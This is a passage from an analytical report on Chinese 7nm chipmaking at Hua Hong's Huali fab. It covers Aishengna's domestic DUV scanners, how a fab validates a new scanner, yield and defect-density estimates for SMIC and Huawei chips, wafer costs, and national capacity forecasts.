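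Only one source gave Reuters the name, but corporate records provide some support. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Its two shareholders are state-owned, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. According to Reuters' source, Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, so its scanner may well have been developed from the one on trial at SMIC.

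"Mass production" is a generous term for Aishengna's output of five machines, which would be under 4% of the about 130 immersion scanners ASML expected to ship in 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China's DUV shock*, more cautiously called it "limited production".

Most of the machines' parts come from China but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back production in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). Japan could therefore stop or slow the programme by restricting exports of those parts. Chinese producers also supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the two main kinds of DUV scanner, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, so a fab with a Chinese scanner would probably still depend on imported resist.

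### Whether Hua Hong has received one

The Information's sources expected the first machines to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT before the end of 2026. None of the three responded to Reuters, and by early December nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a delivery to Hua Hong.

The reports also differ on timing. On 30 July DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems. If three customers shared them, Hua Hong would have had one or two. But a day earlier Reuters had described the deliveries as "expected", and Tom's Hardware still did in August. It would also be odd for a company with supply delays to finish its whole year's production by July. DIGITIMES may have had better information, or it may have mistaken planned deliveries for completed ones.

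Even a confirmed delivery to "Hua Hong" might not be for 7nm production. The Straits Times' version of the report names Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, which almost certainly does not own Fab 6. Journalists often use the Hua Hong names loosely, so the machine could still be meant for Fab 6. But one of the listed company's older lines would be a sensible place to test a new scanner, because overlay errors do less damage there.

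### How a fab validates a scanner

Aishengna's customers would use the first machines for validation, which means testing whether a scanner is good enough for production. The details vary from fab to fab, but validation usually goes like this.

1. **Acceptance.** The maker's engineers install the scanner, print test patterns and measure its resolution, focus and overlay.
2. **Matching.** Every lens distorts the image slightly, and two machines do so in different ways. If one layer comes from an ASML scanner and the next from a Chinese one, the difference adds to the overlay error, so engineers have to adjust one machine to fit the other.
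3. **Split batches.** The fab sends half of a batch through the new scanner for one layer and the other half through a proven one. All the other steps are the same, so a difference in yield probably comes from the scanner.
4. **Finer layers.** If the results are good, engineers move from coarse layers, such as the upper wiring, to more demanding ones.
5. **Endurance.** The scanner has to keep up its speed and accuracy for months without too many breakdowns.

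The split batches take the longest because a 7nm wafer needs two or three months to go through the fab. If each round depends on the results of the last, engineers can complete only four to six in a year. That fits the Financial Times' estimate that a new scanner needs at least a year of repeated adjustments. A scanner that arrived at Fab 6 in the second half of 2026 would therefore be unlikely to print 7nm chips for customers before the second half of 2027.

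Commenting on the July reports, JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times wrote that building a handful of scanners is different from building ones that a fab can use for mass production, which have to stay fast, accurate and dependable across thousands of runs without hurting yield. Nobody has published speed, overlay or yield figures for the Chinese machine.

### Which scanners printed Huali's first 7nm wafers

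Huali probably developed its process on imported scanners. According to Reuters' sources, the research began in 2025 and Biren was using the line for tape-out by March 2026. Aishengna's first deliveries came in the summer of 2026 at the earliest. Huali had to print wafers to develop the process, so it must have used other machines, most likely the ASML immersion scanners that Fab 6 probably already had.

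This argument has a gap. Yuliangsheng had prototypes before Aishengna had products, and Tom's Hardware reported that Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by late 2025, though no one had officially confirmed this. SMIC presumably had at least one of them. Another could have been at Fab 6, which is in the same city as Yuliangsheng and was already working with Yuliangsheng's shareholder SiCarrier. Huali could also have sent some wafers to a test site elsewhere for exposure.

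A slow machine would have been enough for development, so we can't rule out a prototype on grounds of speed. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, a batch of 25 test wafers needs 1,000. A prototype that prints only 50 wafers an hour could finish these in 20 hours.

It would have been a strange choice, however. When a wafer failed, Huali's engineers would not have known whether the new process or the new scanner was at fault. If they were working from SMIC's process, as seems likely, they would also have been adapting a recipe that SMIC had tuned on ASML machines. They already had proven scanners and less than two years to get a line running, so they had little reason to debug a new process and a new scanner at the same time. More plausibly, Fab 6 would use a prototype to print a layer or two for comparison and ASML machines to print the rest.

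Chinese industry leaders also wrote as if no all-Chinese 7nm line existed yet. In a *Science & Technology Review* article, leading academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, proposed goals for the national plan that runs to 2030. One goal was to build a "fully domestically-sourced 7 nm production line" and begin trial operation, as the AI Futures Project reported. Naura would have to help equip such a line, so its executives would probably have known if Huali already had one.

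Imported scanners are therefore by far the most likely explanation for Huali's early 7nm wafers. The timing argument applies only to scanners, since Huali could have bought Chinese etchers, deposition machines and cleaning tools long before 2025.

If Huali reaches 3,000 wafers a month, it will need 120,000 immersion exposures a month, assuming 40 per wafer. An ASML scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time can make about 100,000 exposures a month, so two would be enough. A Chinese machine that prints 50 an hour and runs half the time can make about 18,000, so Huali would need seven, more than Aishengna planned to build for all its customers in 2026. These speeds are only illustrative, but the initial capacity almost certainly depends on ASML machines.

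### Forecasts of Chinese lithography

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, estimated that China would have commercial-scale immersion scanners for 7nm in the mid-2030s. The reports about Aishengna a month later concerned a different milestone, although ChinaTechNews.com treated them as an embarrassment for the forecast.

The AI Futures Project forecast when fabs would use Chinese scanners for large-scale commercial 7nm production. It looked at how long similar progress had taken ASML and the wider industry, then added that time to a comparable starting point in China.

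| Earlier progress | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DUV research machine to TSMC's 7nm production (1988–2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| ASML's first DUV scanner to TSMC's 7nm production (1991–2018) | 27 | SMEE's first comparable scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| ASML's 2007 machines to its 7nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2007–2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
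| ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7nm production (2007–2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The July reports concerned a much earlier stage, in which a company builds a few machines and sends them to customers for testing. The forecast had already allowed for this stage, since it started from Yuliangsheng's prototype and included the plan to begin mass production as early as 2027. If Aishengna started in 2026, it was about a year ahead of that plan, which is a reason to make the forecast slightly earlier but not to discard it.

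The forecast's first two rows measure China's progress by SMEE, although Yuliangsheng overtook it within a few years of being founded. Two of the other assumptions probably understate how fast China can move. ASML had to find out what worked, whereas its Chinese rivals can study finished machines and hire people who have built them. TSMC's 2018 date also includes the time it took to develop the first 7nm process, and SMIC already has a 7nm process. The third row, which gives 2033, therefore looks like a better starting point than the average of all four.

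Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic scanners while they could get ASML's. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". The trial at SMIC shows that this reluctance has begun to ease, and tighter export controls would push fabs further toward domestic scanners.

Other forecasters are more optimistic. In September 2026 the bank UBS expected China to produce immersion scanners in high volume between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Neither forecast is directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's, because China could build many scanners entirely from Chinese parts before they were good enough for 7nm.

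Huali does not need scanners that are ready for large-scale commercial use. A line making a few thousand wafers a month could run on a handful of mediocre scanners if their overlay was good enough. If Aishengna builds 20 machines in 2027 and divides them evenly among three customers, Hua Hong will get six or seven, about as many as it would need according to the slow-scanner calculation. The group could then have enough Chinese scanners for a small 7nm line several years before the mid-2030s, though it would still have to validate them and accept their effect on its yield.

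## What yield and output estimates show

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a yield, output or cost figure for Huali's 7nm line. Estimates for SMIC's 7nm-class chips are the nearest substitute. They suggest Huali could eventually turn a few thousand wafers a month into tens of thousands of working AI dies, though probably far fewer at first.

### Three measures of efficiency

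Journalists report yield most often, but a fab with a good yield can still be slow. If engineers measure every wafer after every exposure and reprint the bad ones, more dies work but the fab finishes fewer wafers.

That speed, measured in wafers per scanner per day, depends on how fast the machine runs, how often it breaks down and how many exposures each wafer needs.

Cost per working chip is what the fab spends on a wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. Outsiders know less about this figure than about any other, though it is the one that matters most to customers.

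### Yield estimates for SMIC's chips

SMIC does not publish yields for its 7nm-class processes. The public figures come from unnamed sources or analysts' inferences, and none is a measurement outsiders can check.

The earliest judgement of SMIC's yield, made by SemiAnalysis in 2023, was favourable. SemiAnalysis compared a small processor core in Huawei's Kirin 9000S, made on N+2, with the same core in a Qualcomm chip made on a newer Samsung process. The two were about equal in speed and power use, which SemiAnalysis attributed partly to poor yield at Samsung and good yield at SMIC. That inference is shaky, because the performance of the chips that were sold is weak evidence of how many SMIC discarded.

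The figures for AI chips are much lower. Wccftech reported that in February 2025 two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier. A claim that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors worked was therefore probably about right, and Huawei kept making them at that yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* had doubted the claim because such production would make no financial sense. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times also reported that the line had become profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60%, in line with similar chips elsewhere.

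Morgan Stanley analysts were less optimistic, putting the 910B's yield at 30% for 2025, rising to 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Bloomberg later reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Chip | Yield | Author | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
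| 2023 | Kirin 9000S phone processor | "Good" | SemiAnalysis | Inferred from performance |
| 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 20% | Press report | Second-hand claim |
| February 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Close to 40% | Financial Times | Two unnamed people |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% | Morgan Stanley | Analysts' estimate |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg | Press report |
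| March 2026 | Data-centre AI chips on N+3 | "Low" | TechInsights | Forecast |

### Why a phone chip yields better

Much of the spread comes from the size of the chips. The simplest formula for yield is

*yield = e^(−A × D)*

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is then the average number of defects per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

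The Kirin 9000S phone chip measures 107 square millimetres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimetres. If 40% of those larger dies work, the Poisson yield formula implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 86% of the phone chips would work. If only 20% of the larger dies work, the density is about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and 77% of the phone chips would work.

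SMIC's yield can therefore be good for phone processors and poor for AI processors on the same process in the same month. This difference also affects what SMIC chooses to make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, wrote that SMIC gave Ascend dies a relatively small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

The Huawei estimates also look less contradictory when the formula is used to convert them to defect densities. Patel and colleagues note that the same die can go into a 910B or a 910C, so Morgan Stanley's 30% corresponds to about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. All three percentages then correspond to densities between 0.14 and 0.24. TSMC's 7nm process reached roughly 0.1 once it was mature.

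These densities are approximate. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies without defects than the formula predicts. Some defect-free dies also fail because they are too slow or need too much voltage.

### Why the estimates still disagree

Sources may define a working chip differently. Designers often build spare circuits into a large AI processor and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 128 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 108 switched on. If a 600 square millimetre die has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 30% of the dies have no defect and another 36% have exactly one. If the designer can rescue half of the dies with one defect, the usable yield rises to 48%. One source could therefore truthfully report 30% and another 48% for the same wafers.

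TSMC, rather than SMIC, made some of Huawei's dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C. If the Financial Times' sources were counting finished 910C processors, their 40% figure may partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

Cambricon's 20% yield figure may describe either of two chips. TrendForce reported that the company's Siyuan 590 entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024, while its successor, the 690, was still in testing. A 20% yield would be unremarkable for a large chip in testing. If the figure describes the 590 after more than a year of production, it is bad news for N+2, and for Huali if Huali is adopting that process.

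### What 3,000 wafers a month could produce

As an illustration, if Huali filled 3,000 wafers a month with AI dies of 600 square millimetres, it would start about 270,000 dies a month, because about 90 fit on each wafer. The wafer figure is a low reading of the "few thousand" in Reuters' report.

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 49 | 148,000 |
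| 0.2 | 30% | 27 | 81,000 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4 or 5 | 13,000 |

The middle row is close to what the published estimates imply for SMIC. Huali will probably start lower, and the bottom row is a plausible starting point for a new line. SMIC had been selling 7nm-class chips for well over a year when the yield on Huawei's AI chips was reportedly 20%, and Huali has no known experience with FinFETs.

Going from the bottom row to the middle one would give Huali six times as many chips from the same machines. Huali could also start with chips smaller than the AI processors Biren designs. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a die the size of the Kirin 9000S would still yield 59%, which is one reason foundries like to start a process with phone or mining chips.

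### Can SMIC's process make data-centre chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights forecast that N+3 would not be viable for AI processors because large dies would have low yields. It thought China might continue anyway, out of national pride rather than for commercial success.

Larger dies have lower yields at the same defect density. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a Kirin 9030 of about 140 square millimetres would yield 76%, and a 665 square millimetre AI die only 26%. The low yield of large dies doesn't rule out SMIC making AI processors, because a processor can consist of several smaller dies in one package.

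Huawei has moved to smaller dies. According to Epoch AI, its Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield, since it now depends much more on SMIC. At the same 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller dies would work. A wafer would then provide about 64 working dies instead of 21, enough for 32 processors instead of 10.

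Each of those processors contains 40% less logic silicon, which reduces the gain, but the wafer still provides about 1.8 times as much working silicon in total. Huawei loses some of this gain in packaging, because each extra die is another chance for the assembly to fail, and a failed package wastes the good dies inside it.

Seven weeks later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) came close to this view, concluding that smaller dies with advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. By then Huawei was mass-producing the first version of the 950, which Epoch AI says uses N+3. TechInsights' March forecast was therefore sound about large dies but too pessimistic about AI chips in general. These processors are still modest by international standards. By Epoch AI's figures, the better version of the 950 has about half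 the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Huali's yield depends heavily on its customers' chip designs. If Biren has designed one very large die, Huali's early yield could be very low, and Biren would have to redesign the chip as several smaller dies.

### How extra exposures slow a scanner down

A scanner's output of finished wafers falls when each layer needs more exposures. If, as before, an ASML immersion scanner prints 200 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, it makes 3,360 exposures a day. This example also assumes that a 7nm wafer has ten fine layers and ten coarser ones that take a single immersion exposure each.

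| Exposures per fine layer | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per scanner per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 168 |
| 2 | 30 | 112 |
| 3 | 40 | 84 |
| 4 | 50 | 67 |

The first row is only a baseline, because making 7nm chips without EUV requires multi-patterning. With three exposures per fine layer, the scanner finishes half as many wafers, but two scanners would still be enough for Huali's 3,000 wafers a month.

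In self-aligned patterning, etching and deposition machines do much of the extra work instead of scanners, so a fab could have enough scanners for 7nm and still have too few etchers.

A scanner's daily output of working dies is the number of wafers it processes multiplied by the number of working dies per wafer. At 84 wafers a day and 27 working dies per wafer, one scanner supports about 2,300 working dies a day. At the 5% yield in the bottom row of the earlier table, it supports fewer than 400.

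Patel and colleagues considered ASML's NXT:1980 scanners perfectly capable of making 7nm-class logic, and probably finer processes too if someone ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. If Huali has only these older machines, its 7nm chips will cost more, but the machines alone won't prevent Huali from making them.

### What a working chip might cost

The price Huali will charge for a 7nm wafer is unknown. Estimates usually put TSMC's price at around $10,000. A press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki gave SMIC's planned 5nm-class process an expected yield of about 30% and a price about 50% above TSMC's. If Huali charged a similar premium at 7nm, a wafer would cost about $15,000.

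At that price, a working 600 square millimetre die costs about $300 with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, $550 with 0.2 and $3,300 with 0.5. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, an AI processor. A seller charging that much could accept a yield that would make cheap phone chips unprofitable.

Morgan Stanley expected a 910B to cost Huawei 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) in 2025 and a 910C 110,000 yuan. At a 30% yield, a wafer provides about 24 working 910B dies. If the 50,000 yuan were for silicon alone, Huawei would be paying roughly $170,000 per wafer, which is not believable. Presumably most of the money goes on memory, packaging and testing, or the figure is closer to a selling price.

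But the figure of $15,000 per wafer assumes a busy line. If Huali spent $1 billion on machines and wrote them off over five years, then at 3,000 wafers a month the machines would add about $5,600 to the cost of each wafer, and twice that if the line ran at half capacity. Small lines are expensive even when they work well, because their development and support staff cost nearly as much as a large line's.

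### How much 7nm capacity China has

The estimates of China's capacity differ by more than the estimates of yield.

| Estimate | Wafers per month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | China's output at 7nm and possibly 5nm level |
| UBS, reported in February 2026 | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 28/22nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below |
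| Huali's plan | A few thousand by the end of 2026 | Initial 7nm capacity |

The estimates from UBS and Patel's group are hard to reconcile. China produces a lot of 28nm chips, so if UBS is right about the total, SMIC can't have had close to 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm. Tom's Hardware drew the same conclusion from the UBS figure. Idle capacity probably doesn't explain the difference, because SMIC is unlikely to have left half its best line unused while customers were waiting for it. SMIC's 7nm output in early 2026 was therefore probably closer to Nikkei's figure.

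Huali's 3,000 wafers a month would be 3% of the national target of 100,000 a month within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources also described a goal of adding another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Under the scanner assumptions above, with 40 exposures per wafer, the first target needs at least 40 ASML immersion machines and the second another 200. China may already own enough suitable machines for the first target, but the second looks out of reach unless China buys many more from ASML or makes its own scanners in quantity.

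A more pessimistic December 2025 notice from SMU, a university in Singapore, stated that the resources for making 7nm chips in China were largely exhausted and that breakthroughs might take at least five years. It gave no figures. Huali's plan, which Reuters reported three months later, is evidence that there was still room for at least a modest expansion.

### The queue for wafers

Huali's planned capacity of a few thousand wafers a month is similar to what Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, would need. Huawei's target of 750,000 of these processors for 2026 requires 1.5 million dies. To make them, SMIC would need about 2,000 wafers a month with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, or about 6,500 with 0.5. Huali's plain 7nm process can't make the chip without a redesign.

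Huawei may get fewer dies than it wants. JP Morgan expected the company to receive 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese producers in 2026, according to the hardware site 3DTested. That would be enough for 400,000 to 425,000 processors with two dies each.

Phone processors and other designers' AI chips need the same wafers. Every ten million processors the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 2,500 wafers a month at 0.2 defects. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

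In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity for Huawei's AI chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits next to the processor, to be the bottleneck. Epoch AI also considers HBM the tighter limit on Huawei. Both views can be right, because Huawei gets priority for SMIC's wafers and smaller designers have to wait.

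Those smaller designers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a second foundry would not supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will take 75% of the HBM that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces in 2026. Biren and the rest would have to share what remains, find foreign memory or use slower types, as Huawei does in the 950PR. Without enough memory, working dies that Huali makes for Biren could go unused.

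### Why a low-yield line can keep running

US controls have cut Huali's likely customers, Huawei and Biren, off from TSMC's advanced processes, so they can realistically only buy expensive chips from Huali or wait for capacity at SMIC. Without those controls, a foundry with a 5% or even a 20% yield would lose its customers to TSMC.

SMIC's results reflect the shortage. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, nearly tripled its net profit to $479 million and told customers to expect higher prices. Overall, foundry prices had risen an average of 5% to 15% since the first quarter, according to Yicai Global's *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter*.

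SMIC's revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported that demand for AI-related chips had exceeded the company's forecast. But the examples co-chief executive Zhao Haijun gave were power-management, memory and controller chips, which are mostly made on older processes. The results show that SMIC can afford an inefficient 7nm line, but not whether it makes money.

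The Financial Times reported that Huawei's AI chips became profitable at a yield of close to 40%, which is the only public hint of the break-even point. The chips were presumably losing money at 20%, but production continued.

The government has reason to accept such losses because it wants a supply of AI chips that the US can't cut off, and it has pressed the big chipmakers to expand. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes Huawei as the centre of a network of roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, with a goal of about 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. Hua Hong Group and its state-backed investors put about 27.6 billion yuan into Huali in 2025. Owners with these aims can treat early losses as spending on training engineers and testing Chinese machines.

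Money can replace a scrapped wafer, but it can't recover the scanner time or the two or three months that the wafer spent in the fab. While the US orders hold up new American machines for Fab 6, raising the yield is probably the quickest way for Huali to get more chips from it.
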